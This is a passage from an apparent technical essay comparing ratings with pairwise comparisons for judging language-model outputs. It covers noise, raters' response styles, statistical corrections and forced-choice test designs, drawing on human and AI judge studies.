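If the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the highest correlation one would expect to observe if both formats measured exactly the same thing is the square root of their product, about 0.75. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.56 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation that, by coincidence, is also about 0.75. Noise would then explain a good part of the gap between 0.56 and 1, but the formats would still measure somewhat different things.

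The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities of the two measures. It is 0.86 if they are 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.66 if they are 0.8 and 0.9. A retest with ten people is too small to estimate the reliabilities precisely enough to tell whether ratings and comparisons measure nearly the same preference or clearly different ones.

The reliability used in the correction also has to cover the right kind of error. When the same person is retested, a lasting taste, such as a dislike of long answers, counts as reliable. If different people do the ratings and the comparisons, their differing tastes lower the correlation between formats but not the retest reliability, so the correction doesn't remove this loss, which then looks like an effect of the format. For a study like that of Bansal and colleagues, reliability should be measured across different people judging the same answers. When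 the same people use both formats in one sitting, carry-over from one task to the other raises the correlation and can hide a real difference.

### Disagreement is commonest between close answers

Disagreements were more common between answers of similar quality, as we would expect if noise caused them, because a small error can change the winner of a close pair. When both formats had a winner in the human data, the average rating gap was 1.58 points for pairs on which they agreed and 1.28 for pairs on which they disagreed. The four workers who compared a pair were also more evenly split when the formats disagreed. In the memory study, people who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better", though there were so few judgments that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nonetheless evaluated their reward model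 only on the stronger preferences.

Agreement between the two formats falls more steeply for AI judges when answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had thirteen language models score answers directly and also compare them in pairs. The answer GPT-5-Chat scored higher also won the comparison in 78% of pairs when the answers differed clearly in quality, but in only 42% when they were all similarly good. The lowest result for any model on the similarly good answers was 20%. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time if neither format allowed ties, so many of these mismatches are presumably ties rather than reversals.

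In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent model in comparisons. It changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed on only 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the harder ones. But its scores didn't match its comparisons on 32% of the easier pairs and 68% of the harder ones. Inconsistent comparisons can't account for gaps this large, which suggests that the cause lies mostly in the scores. They may be too coarse, too noisy, or based on different criteria.

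Comparisons can produce a winner even when two answers are almost equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. It still picked winners when it saw the answers in pairs, but on many of the closest questions it picked different winners on different runs. A dataset that records only one run makes the preference look firm.

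People are less reliable too when two answers are close in quality. In the study with thirteen models, 20 graduate students also compared answers, and each pair was shown in both orders, to different students. Their verdicts conflicted on about 15% of the easier pairs and 33% of the harder ones.

Bias, as well as noise, could cause disagreements mainly among close pairs. Suppose people add 0.5 to the value of detailed answers when they compare but not when they rate. This can reverse the order of two answers only if their values differ by less than 0.5, so most disagreements would be among close pairs. To tell bias from noise, one has to check whether comparisons consistently favour the same kind of answer when they disagree with ratings.

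### The same people in both formats

Translation researchers have worried about noisy judgments for much longer than reward-model developers. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow doubted rating scales partly because evaluators agreed poorly with each other and with their own earlier ratings. They ran three pairs of experiments on the fluency and clarity of texts, and each pair had one experiment with ratings and one with comparisons. By about that time, the main annual competition in machine translation had switched from five-point scales to rankings because people agreed more when ranking. It later returned to scores, first on a scale from 0 to 100 and then based on counts of marked errors.

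Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, avoided the problem of separate groups by having the same three professional translators judge each passage in every format. The passages were news translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. In one task, the translators saw a single translation, marked its errors and noted how serious each was, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In another, they marked errors the same way in two translations shown side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, or that they were about the same.

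The researchers then checked how often two tasks put a pair of translations in the same order, counting ties as a possible verdict:

| Tasks compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Errors marked separately vs. choice side by side | 0.55 |
| Errors marked side by side vs. choice side by side | 0.63 |
| Errors marked separately vs. errors marked side by side | 0.64 |

Given the tie rates in this study, unrelated verdicts would agree on roughly 40% of pairs. When the same translators marked errors in translations shown separately and side by side, agreement between the two sets of verdicts was only 24 points above chance. Agreement was about as low when the translations were always shown side by side but the translators marked errors in one task and chose between the translations in the other. When both the display and the task changed, agreement was a further eight or nine points lower.

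Those eight or nine points may come from the format, but the study did not repeat any task unchanged, so we don't know how much disagreement noise alone would produce. The time between tasks may also have contributed, because the translators marked errors in single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side tasks in 2024. They also agreed poorly with one another in all three tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, ranged from 0.22 to 0.36 and was lowest for translations judged alone.

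Some of this noise arose because translators who saw two translations separately often marked a mistake in one and missed the same mistake in the other. This made the translation with the marked mistake look worse. Showing the translations side by side removed much of this random error. For Chinese to English, translators marked shared errors consistently in 68% of cases when they saw both translations, compared with 27% when they worked on one at a time.

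Scores built from marked errors were seldom equal here, so only about 7% of pairs tied, compared with 16% to 19% in the side-by-side choice. In the Alpaca data, the ratings tied more often than the comparisons. Which format has more ties evidently depends on how fine the scale is and how the form words its middle option, and a large part of the "inconsistency" between formats will depend on the same choices.

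Most of the disagreement disappeared when Song and colleagues averaged over many passages to rank whole translation systems. The three tasks gave the same order for nine of ten pairs of systems, and the choice task's reversal of the tenth was small enough to be chance. This is what we would expect from noise, which averages out. A format can therefore be good enough for ranking systems even when it is too unreliable for labelling single outputs. However, a format bias that affects all systems equally would also leave the ranking unchanged, so this agreement can't rule one out.

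In part of their study, Hwang and colleagues also collected both kinds of judgment from the same expert in the same session. Each expert scored three reports for relevance, coverage and citation quality, then ranked them overall. Some experts' rankings followed their own scores more closely than others' did. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims, so an average of the scores would misstate what each of them preferred. This mismatch arises because the scores judge parts of a report and the ranking judges the whole, and it would remain even if both experts were perfectly consistent.

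### A bigger contrast among lawyers

The format made a much larger difference in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good and intermediate versions of legal documents, and 51 lawyers judged them across 30 tasks. The lawyers alternated between scoring each version against a detailed checklist and comparing the versions in pairs, but no lawyer judged the same task in both formats.

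When comparing two versions, the lawyers chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their checklist scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance, and the checklists took more than twice as long. When the researchers combined all the judgments on each task, the comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while the checklists hardly recovered it. Differences between lawyers probably don't explain the gap, since they all worked in both formats.

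Length is a more likely explanation. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones and had returning lawyers compare 300 of these new pairs. They estimate that about two-thirds of the original preference for the better versions was associated with length. Without that share, the preference falls from 17 percentage points above chance to about 6, not far above the checklists' 4. The comparisons may have reflected length more than quality. But a longer legal document may be better because it covers more exceptions, as the researchers point out, and the experiment can't separate length from quality.

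The checklists are also an unusual kind of rating. Versions of different intended quality received the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so the checklists may have covered the wrong things. A lawyer who scored each document from 1 to 7 on overall impression might have done better. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which used such overall scores for aesthetic judgments, still found that experts agreed more when comparing than when rating, but the difference was much smaller.

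### Disagreement that has a direction

Bansal and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the formats differ systematically. One is an example in which the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and naming each person only once. Answer 1 was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges. Answer 2 was a rambling story that broke more of the rules and ended by giving away the solution. Raters gave the short answer 4, 4 and 5 and the long one 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the long one ignored the instructions. People comparing the two preferred the longer, denser answer by two votes to one, and one worker called the shorter one "kind of boring". The paper's abstract reverses this result, saying that raters favoured denser answers and people making comparisons favoured accuracy.

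The explanations suggest that raters checked each answer against the task, while two of the people who compared the answers asked which was more enjoyable or made more sense. That would mean the two formats measure different things. But the ratings and comparisons came from different people, and the contradiction would have disappeared if one of the three comparison votes had gone the other way. Length was not a general cause of the inconsistency. Across 1,800 human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and scores didn't rise with length.

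The more substantial evidence comes from training two reward models, one on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest (best-of-64). People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When people gave ratings, the ratings-trained model's picks did slightly better, gaining 5.0 points over ordinary Alpaca answers, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model's picks.

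Each format thus favoured the model trained on the same format. But with 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The human results could also arise if the comparison-trained model were better and the ratings were too noisy to detect it, because noise shrinks measured differences towards zero.

In another version of the experiment, however, the order reversed, which noise can't so easily cause. This version used reward models built on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The ratings-trained model led by 47.7% to 42.0% when judged by ratings, and the comparison-trained model led by 47.3% to 43.9% when judged by comparisons. The reversal remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the choice of loss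 doesn't explain it. When they fine-tuned Alpaca on the reward models' picks, the pattern remained but was much weaker, with leads of about one point in each direction.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5's scores and comparisons depend on partly different qualities of a response. Random errors would largely cancel out over tens of thousands of training labels, but a consistent bias would carry over into the reward model, and GPT-3.5 would then favor the results when judging in the same format. Because GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts, this is mainly evidence about GPT-3.5. The human verdicts avoid this circularity, and they show no clear reversal.

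A direct test for people would have the same annotators judge the same outputs twice in each format, several days apart and in random order. Suppose the two rounds of ratings gave the same winner for 75% of pairs, and the two rounds of comparisons did so for 70%. In the simple model without ties, if ratings and comparisons reflected the same latent value, they would agree on about 72% of pairs. If they agreed on only 60%, neither noise nor differences between groups of annotators could explain the 12-point gap, since the same people made all the judgments. None of the studies above collected all four sets of judgments.

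## How raters' habits distort scores

Asking the same people to judge twice measures their random error but not their habits. A rater who avoids 7s this week will probably avoid them next week too, so the habit makes the scores look reliable. Pooling raters' scores assumes that the raters share such habits or that an analyst can correct for the differences.

### Habits as moved thresholds

A response style is a person's lasting preference for certain scale categories, whatever the question. People with an extreme response style favour the ends of the scale, and people with a midpoint style favour the middle. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Severity means scoring everything lower than other raters do, and leniency means scoring everything higher.

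We can describe all of these habits as changes in a rater's thresholds. The table shows how five raters would score a poor output and a good one on a 1–7 scale if their ratings had no random error.

| Rater | Thresholds | Score at θ = −1.4 | Score at θ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Severe (all shifted up by 1) | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2 | 4 |
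| Lenient (all shifted down by 1) | −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Extreme (squeezed to half) | −1.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 1 | 7 |
| Midpoint (spread to triple) | −7.5, −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 | 4 | 4 |

*Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* (Huang, 2016) describes a model that multiplies each person's thresholds by a number, ω. A value below 1 moves the thresholds closer together, so the person reaches the ends of the scale sooner, while a value above 1 spreads them out and keeps more answers near the middle.

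This treats the extreme and midpoint styles as opposites, which is only roughly right. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint*, analysed a German survey of 7,570 students. Students' shares of endpoint and midpoint answers correlated at −0.40, so the two styles are related but far from exact opposites. Someone who mostly uses 1, 4 and 7 has both styles, and no single ω describes that person.

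### When agreement is the problem and when leniency is

When a form asks "Is this response helpful?" or how far the rater agrees that "the response is accurate", the rater may answer favorably out of a general readiness to agree, which is called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in surveys of people. A 1–7 quality scale or a thumbs-up button contains no statement to agree with, so a rater who uses one to give everything high scores is showing leniency rather than acquiescence.

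Asking the question both ways separates acquiescence from leniency. Suppose a neutral rater answers on a seven-point agreement scale, giving 5 to "the response is helpful" and 3 to "the response is unhelpful". An acquiescent rater with the same opinion adds a point to each, giving 6 and 4. To combine the answers, the analyst reverses the second by subtracting it from 8, then averages the two. Both raters average 5, so the acquiescence cancels out. A lenient rater would answer 6 and 2, which average 6 after the reversal, so the leniency remains.

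Balanced wording, which pairs a statement with its opposite, corrects only for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It assumes that this tendency is equally strong for both statements and that raters notice the reversal. If a rater misses the "un-" in "unhelpful", the analyst reverses an answer that should have been left as it was.

### How two raters can reverse an order they agree on

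Suppose two raters agree that output X has a value of 1.0 and output Y has a value of 1.5. The first rater has an extreme style and gives a score of 4 + 3θ, capped at 7, where θ is the output's value. The second has a midpoint style and gives 4 + 0.7θ, rounded to a whole number. If the first rater scores only X and the second scores only Y, X gets a 7 and Y gets a 5.05, which rounds to 5. X scores two points higher, although both raters value Y more. A hundred raters of the first kind scoring X and a hundred of the second kind scoring Y would produce the same averages, so a larger sample doesn't help if the mix of raters differs between the outputs.

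Having each rater score both outputs removes the false lead. The extreme rater gives 7 and 7 and the midpoint rater gives 5 and 5. How much of the true difference survives depends on the habit:

- A shift cancels. If a severe rater takes one point off both scores, the difference between them stays the same.
- A stretch keeps the order but changes the margin. Before capping and rounding, the extreme rater's scores are 7.0 and 8.5 and the midpoint rater's are 4.7 and 5.05. Both put Y first, but one shows a gap of 1.5 and the other a gap of 0.35 for the same true difference of 0.5.
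- A cap destroys information. No number of extreme raters of this kind can separate X from Y, because they give both the top score. Rounding does the same to the midpoint rater's scores.

The extreme rater could still give different scores to two weaker outputs. Outputs with values of 0.2 and 0.7 would score 4.6 and 6.1, both below the cap. Either rater would choose Y over X if asked to compare them directly, because a comparison doesn't use the scale.

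Because raters use scales differently, it matters how developers assign outputs to them. If the assignment is random, differences in habit mostly add noise to the training data. But if severe raters judge the computer code and lenient ones judge the poetry, a reward model trained by regression can learn to score code lower than poetry of the same quality. Developers can avoid this by comparing only scores from the same rater and recording which output won. However, this discards pairs in which both outputs got the top score, and the size of the gap between two scores still depends as much on the rater as on the outputs.

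### How lasting the habits are

Response styles carry over well from one set of questions to another. Zhang and Wang estimated the students' extreme and midpoint tendencies from nine questions about confidence in their learning. They then measured how often the same students chose the ends or the middle on 60 other seven-point questions, which had little in common (the average absolute correlation between two of them was 0.06). Depending on the statistical model, the estimated extreme tendency correlated at 0.64 or 0.65 with the share of end answers on the 60 questions, and the estimated midpoint tendency correlated at 0.58 or 0.39 with the share of middle answers.

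The differences between students were also too large to be due to chance. On average, students chose an end of the scale 29% of the time, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between students. If every student had had the same 29% chance of doing so on every question, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points.

The students answered all these questions in one survey, so their answers show consistency across topics but not over time. Based on earlier studies, Zhang and Wang regard styles as stable over time too. Huang takes the same view, as do Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*. But some of the research Huang reviews concluded that longer and more ambiguous questions draw more extreme answers, so styles may depend partly on the material. All of this evidence also comes from people describing themselves, and someone who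 reports being "totally" confident or "not at all" nervous may still use the whole scale when scoring a chatbot's answers.

A rater's severity may be less steady than their style. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may change over the course of an assessment, and that a score may depend on the items the rater saw just before. For example, a rater who has just read ten bad answers may score a mediocre one more generously. If severity changes over time, a correction fitted to the first week of annotation could be wrong by the fourth.

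### When scores pile up at the ends

When people annotate AI outputs, their scores can cluster at the ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) scored questions about research papers, some written by human reviewers and others by language models. They judged whether each question took effort to answer, cited evidence from the paper and dealt with the paper's actual content. The researchers did the annotation themselves, and in a pilot they rated each criterion from 1 to 5. A quarter of the way through, more than 85% of their ratings were a 1 or a 5, and they switched to yes/no judgments.

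The questions may have deserved these extreme scores, even though the pattern looks like an extreme response style. Whether a question cites something specific from the paper is nearly a yes/no matter, so few questions would fall in between. The questions also varied widely in quality. In a later evaluation with the yes/no criteria, human-written questions averaged 1.57 points out of 3, while those from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 0.05, so even a neutral rater would give nearly all of that model's questions the lowest score.

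Scores that bunch on one side are ambiguous in the same way. The scores in Bansal and colleagues' data were mostly high, which could mean that the judges were lenient or that most of the answers were decent.

Carelessness is another possible cause. Someone who clicks 4 all the way down a page can look like someone with a midpoint or agreeable style. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, studied 743 online workers and found that signs of carelessness were only modestly related to response styles. An analyst can remove people who fail attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, but removing everyone with an extreme style would therefore discard honest judgments.

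Identifying a rater's style requires comparing how different raters score similar outputs. If developers assign outputs at random and one rater gives 60% of them a 1 or a 7 while the others do so 20% of the time, the outputs can't explain the difference. Having raters score the same outputs is better still, because it shows whether one rater gives a 7 to outputs that others score 5. The overall share of 1s and 5s in the pilot doesn't allow either comparison.

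### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction, centring, subtracts each rater's average from all of that rater's scores. This removes differences in severity if every rater saw outputs of the same average quality. If one rater happened to get better outputs, centring removes that real difference in quality as if it were leniency. Dividing the centred scores by the rater's standard deviation also corrects for how widely each rater spreads their scores, provided that the outputs were equally varied. Huang cites research on questionnaires in which this kind of adjustment removed real differences along with the response styles.

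Centring each rater's scores can make them less accurate when each rater scores only a few outputs. Suppose the outputs' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and each rater scores four of them at random. The average quality of a batch then varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and centring adds this variation to every score as error. If the scores themselves have no random error, centring improves them only when the raters' severity has a standard deviation above 0.5. This may be why John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that his team had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

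Many-facet Rasch models estimate severity and quality at the same time, so raters no longer need equally good outputs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for 1–5 ratings of summaries on several dimensions, fitting it separately to human and AI raters:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τc

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of getting a high score on that dimension, and τc the threshold between scores c and c + 1. If θ = 1 and δ = τc = 0, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is 2.7 times as likely to give a score of c + 1 as a score of c. For a rater with ρ = 1, the two scores are equally likely. The model estimates ρ by comparing raters who scored the same summaries or are linked by a chain of shared summaries. If one team judges only code and another only poetry, adding 1 to both the severity of every code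 rater and the quality of every code answer changes none of the predictions, so the scores fit strict raters judging good code as well as they fit lenient raters judging worse code.

Because each rater gets a single ρ and all raters share the same τ, this version corrects shifts but not stretches. It also assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every output throughout the job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* describes extensions that allow for drifting severity, response styles or raters of unequal consistency. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the method to judgments of hate speech, however, follows a tradition that favours keeping the model simple. In that tradition the data must fit the model, so a rater whose scores don't fit is a reason to examine the rater or the questions, not to add parameters.

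Questionnaire researchers have developed other models for the extreme and midpoint styles. One, the response-tree model, splits a rating into several decisions. Alarcon and Lee explain that a person using a five-point scale first decides whether to take the middle option, then which side to take, and finally whether to go to the end of that side. If a person avoids the middle 80% of the time, then takes the positive side 70% of the time and goes to the end 40% of the time, the chance of a 5 is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 22%. The analyst estimates a separate tendency for each decision and uses the choice of side as the measure of opinion.

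This model treats choosing an endpoint of the scale as purely a matter of style. That is doubtful for AI outputs, because an excellent answer should get a 5 more often than a merely good one, and the model would discard that information. Choosing the midpoint can also reflect real opinion. In Zhang and Wang's data, the midpoint tendency estimated by the tree model correlated at −0.34 with the students' grades, while the raw share of middle answers on the 60 other questions correlated at only −0.11.

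The multidimensional nominal response model keeps the opinion in every category and adds the styles to it. In a simplified form for a 1–7 scale, the chance of a score of k is proportional to

exp(kθ + E × [k is 1 or 7] + M × [k is 4] + bk)

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and bk reflects how popular the category is in general. E and M are the rater's extreme and midpoint tendencies, so a rater can have both. Raising E by 1 multiplies the odds of a 7 over a 6 by 2.7, whatever the output. The model therefore assumes that a style adds the same push everywhere and that a strong enough style can make up for a lower value. Huang objects that there is no theoretical reason for such a trade-off, and that researchers decide arbitrarily which categories count as extreme.

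Seitz and colleagues used this model on 3,046 job applicants who took a personality test. They added a dimension for faking, whose effect on each question depended on which answers looked desirable. The model fitted clearly better with this dimension than with response styles alone. A rater who believes a client wants high scores might be in a similar position to these applicants, and a correction for lasting response styles would miss that.

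Zhang and Wang found that such corrections made students' confidence scores less dependent on response style but no better at predicting grades, as they should. Before correction, the scores correlated at 0.17 with how often students chose the ends of the scale on other questions, and the corrections brought this to within 0.04 of zero. The correlation between confidence and grades was 0.56 before correction and between 0.53 and 0.55 after it. In simulations, however, Huang found that ignoring styles changed people's rank order substantially. These results can both be right because the damage depends on how strong the styles are and how many answers the analyst averages. Huang also found that estimates improve with longer tests and larger samples. These models therefore have enough data for an annotator who has scored hundreds of outputs, but not for a user who has clicked one thumbs-up.

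### What remains when the habits are unknown

All these corrections depend on assumptions about the form of raters' habits. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, asked how useful scores are if the analyst knows only that each rater gives a better item a higher score. One rater might use only the top of the scale, and another might give most items similar scores and spread out the rest. Many researchers believed that only the order of each rater's scores was usable in this situation.

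In Wang and Shah's basic case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither rater has scored both items, so a method that uses only each rater's own ranking must guess. Picking the item with the higher score can do no better. If one rater always scores above the other, this method picks whichever item that rater happened to get, which is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scoring habits. With more raters, comparing average or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing either.

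A rule that includes some chance does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Take X and Y from the example above, without the cap or the rounding. If the extreme rater scores X and the midpoint rater scores Y, X leads by 7.0 to 5.05, and the rule still picks Y 17% of the time. If they swap, Y leads by 8.5 to 4.7 and the rule picks it 90% of the time. Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 53% of the time. This works because when two assignments give opposite winners, the correct one always has the larger gap. A rule that trusts large gaps more than small ones therefore comes out ahead.

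The guarantee is weak, since the rule may beat guessing only slightly. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated raters, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while picking the higher score made none. When one rater always scored a full point higher than the other, the rule still made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and picking the higher score did no better than guessing. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

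The result holds only if different values always get different scores. With the cap and rounding restored, X leads 7 to 5 under one assignment and Y leads 7 to 5 under the other. The gaps are equal, and the rule is right exactly half the time.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies coarse rating scales. In its model, everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each person has a single, unknown threshold and gives a thumbs-up to everything above it. Two items can be put in order only from the ratings of someone whose threshold lies between them, because everyone else gives a thumbs-up to both or to neither.

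Ranking n items almost perfectly from ratings requires a number of people that grows with n², while sorting them by pairwise comparisons takes a number of questions that grows only with n log n. For 100 items whose values are distributed like the thresholds, the formula implies that 10,000 people, and so at least 10,000 ratings, would leave about one neighbouring pair undecided. Sorting the same items takes about 700 comparisons. A seven-point scale has six thresholds instead of one, which reduces the number of people needed by a factor of six if each person's thresholds are independent. A rough ranking also needs far fewer people. If their number grows only in proportion to the number of items, their ratings can still place each item to within a fixed number of ranks on average.

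The two results are compatible because Wang and Shah assume a continuous scale. Finely graded scores contain information beyond each rater's ranking, even when the analyst knows nothing about the raters. A coarse scale loses much of that information, and distinguishing items with similar ratings then takes many raters.

In Villemaud and colleagues' model, differences in severity also have a benefit. If all raters had the same thresholds and made no random errors, two outputs that fell between the same neighbouring thresholds would tie no matter how many raters scored them. Raters with different thresholds can separate them, so training everyone to use the scale identically makes individual scores easier to interpret but may lose fine distinctions in the average. Varied thresholds help most when they fall within the range of quality that the outputs cover. If most answers are good, lenient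 raters who give nearly all of them a thumbs-up add almost nothing to the ranking, and a stricter question would be more informative.

### AI models as raters

AI judges' habits differ from people's and from one another's. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the judges it tested were 96.5% accurate on average, but on near-agreement cases their rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A longer, more detailed prompt lowered the overall rate from 81% to 52%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges' scores crowded near the top of a ten-point scale and often tied, while *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which they crowded towards the middle. Models don't reproduce human styles even when asked to answer as particular people. In *Probable but Not Valid*,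 Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 language models fill in a workplace survey on behalf of real employees. The employees chose an end of the scale 27% of the time and the middle 21% of the time, compared with 3% and 38% for the median model. Braun found that five older models leaned towards "no" in English, in most cases even when "no" meant agreement. If a single judge with a fixed prompt scores every output, its severity cancels out when the outputs are compared. Replacing the judge or rewriting the prompt partway through shifts the thresholds, so later outputs can look better or worse than earlier ones without any change in quality.

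## What forced choice removes and what it adds

A harsh rater and a generous one will still choose the same output if they agree on which is better, so comparisons seem to be a cleaner measure than ratings. Psychologists hoped for the same benefit when they began replacing rating scales in personality tests with forced choice, a format in which people must choose between statements or rank them instead of rating each one.

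### Why a choice hides a rater's habits

Leniency and extreme responding move a rater's thresholds, but a plain choice doesn't use thresholds, so neither habit can affect it. Acquiescence has no effect either, because the rater isn't asked whether they agree. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, describe resistance to these biases and to faking as the format's main attractions. On a rating scale, a job applicant can claim to be both extremely friendly and extremely hard-working. A test that makes the applicant choose between the two allows at most one of those claims.

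The protection weakens when the form offers more than a plain choice. With five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", some annotators will choose "much better" far more readily than others, and people also differ in how readily they call a tie. Developers may accept this because the extra steps carry information. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) gives a formula for the share of the information in a preference that survives in the recorded answer. For a plain choice, that share is 64% when the two options appeal equally, but only 13% when the difference between them is twice the size of the noise. With ten steps, it is typically more than 85%.

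### When everyone gets the same total

Suppose a personality test has ten pairs of statements, each with one about extraversion and one about conscientiousness. Choosing a statement earns a point for its trait, so everyone's points add up to ten. Jill is very sociable and very conscientious, so she finds each choice hard and ends up with about five points for each trait. Jack is neither, but he also ends up with about five for each.

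Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits is stronger, but not whether Jill is more conscientious than Jack, which is what an employer wants to know.

Thurstonian item response models try to recover scores that allow such comparisons. They assume that each statement has a certain appeal for each person:

appeal = μ + λη + ε

Here η is the person's level of the trait, λ (the loading) is how strongly the trait affects the statement's appeal, μ is the statement's general popularity, and ε is random noise with variance ψ². People choose the statement that appeals to them more, so

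P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ((μ1 − μ2 + λ1η1 − λ2η2) / √(ψ1² + ψ2²))

where Φ converts a value into a probability using the normal curve. If both loadings are 0.7, only the difference between the two traits matters, and Jill and Jack look identical. If the loadings are 0.8 and 0.6, raising both traits by 1 increases the first statement's advantage by 0.2, so the choices do contain a trace of the person's overall level.

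That trace is small. In Bürkner's formulas, a pair with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 provides at most 0.49 units of information about the difference between the traits and 0.04 about their average. The pair provides more information about the average if the second statement describes the opposite of its trait, as "I leave work until the last minute" does for conscientiousness. Jill would then choose the sociable statement and Jack the one about putting off work. If the second loading is −0.6, the pair can provide 1.96 units of information about the average, as much as 49 of the original pairs.

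Test designers call this mixed keying. Bürkner proves that, under some symmetry assumptions, the best design uses it in exactly half the pairs. In an example with five traits and 20 pairs, where each trait has a standard deviation of 1 across people, such a design estimates each trait with a standard error of 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the best design without mixed keying.

In a mixed pair, an applicant can see at once that enjoying company sounds better than leaving work until the last minute. Such pairs measure a person's level well only if the person answers honestly, and a main reason for using forced choice was the fear that people won't. In *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* (2023), Jansen and Schulze likewise conclude that mixing such statements defeats the format's purpose. They also argue that the usual practice of presenting statements in blocks, often of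 three, biases the results.

Measuring more traits helps somewhat. In a test of two traits, someone who is very high on one and nearly as high on the other will keep rejecting statements about the second, and so get a low score on it. With 30 traits, that person can choose statements about the second trait over statements about the other 28. Schulte and colleagues simulated tests with 5 to 30 traits. Without mixed keying, the estimates remained partly ipsative even at 30. People's estimated averages across all traits never correlated above 0.85 with their true averages, even with unusually high loadings. With loadings typical of a real questionnaire, the margin of error around an average person's score on one trait covered 63% of the population.

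*Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* (Xiao, Liu and Li, 2017) combined forced choices with Likert ratings, which measure how much someone agrees with a statement. It simulated a test with two traits, 20 questions and no mixed pairs. With choices alone, the test's reliability was 0.27. Replacing four questions with ratings raised it to 0.62, and replacing twelve raised it to 0.80. The ratings added information about how high the traits were to what the choices showed about the difference between them.

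However, the simulated people had no response styles, and the same traits determined their ratings and their choices, so the simulation assumed two of the premises that pooling depends on. Reliability also kept rising with the share of ratings, so a test made up entirely of ratings, which Xiao and colleagues did not simulate, might have been more reliable still.

### How well two versions of a test agree

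Schulte and colleagues cite three studies that compared people's scores on forced-choice and rating scales for the same traits. The average correlations were 0.76, 0.79 and 0.62. If each version had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for attenuation would raise them to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.78. Measurement error could then explain nearly all of the gap between the observed correlations and 1 in the first two studies, but not in the third. The actual reliabilities may differ from 0.8. Schulte and colleagues also suspect that the meanings of the traits change at least slightly between formats.

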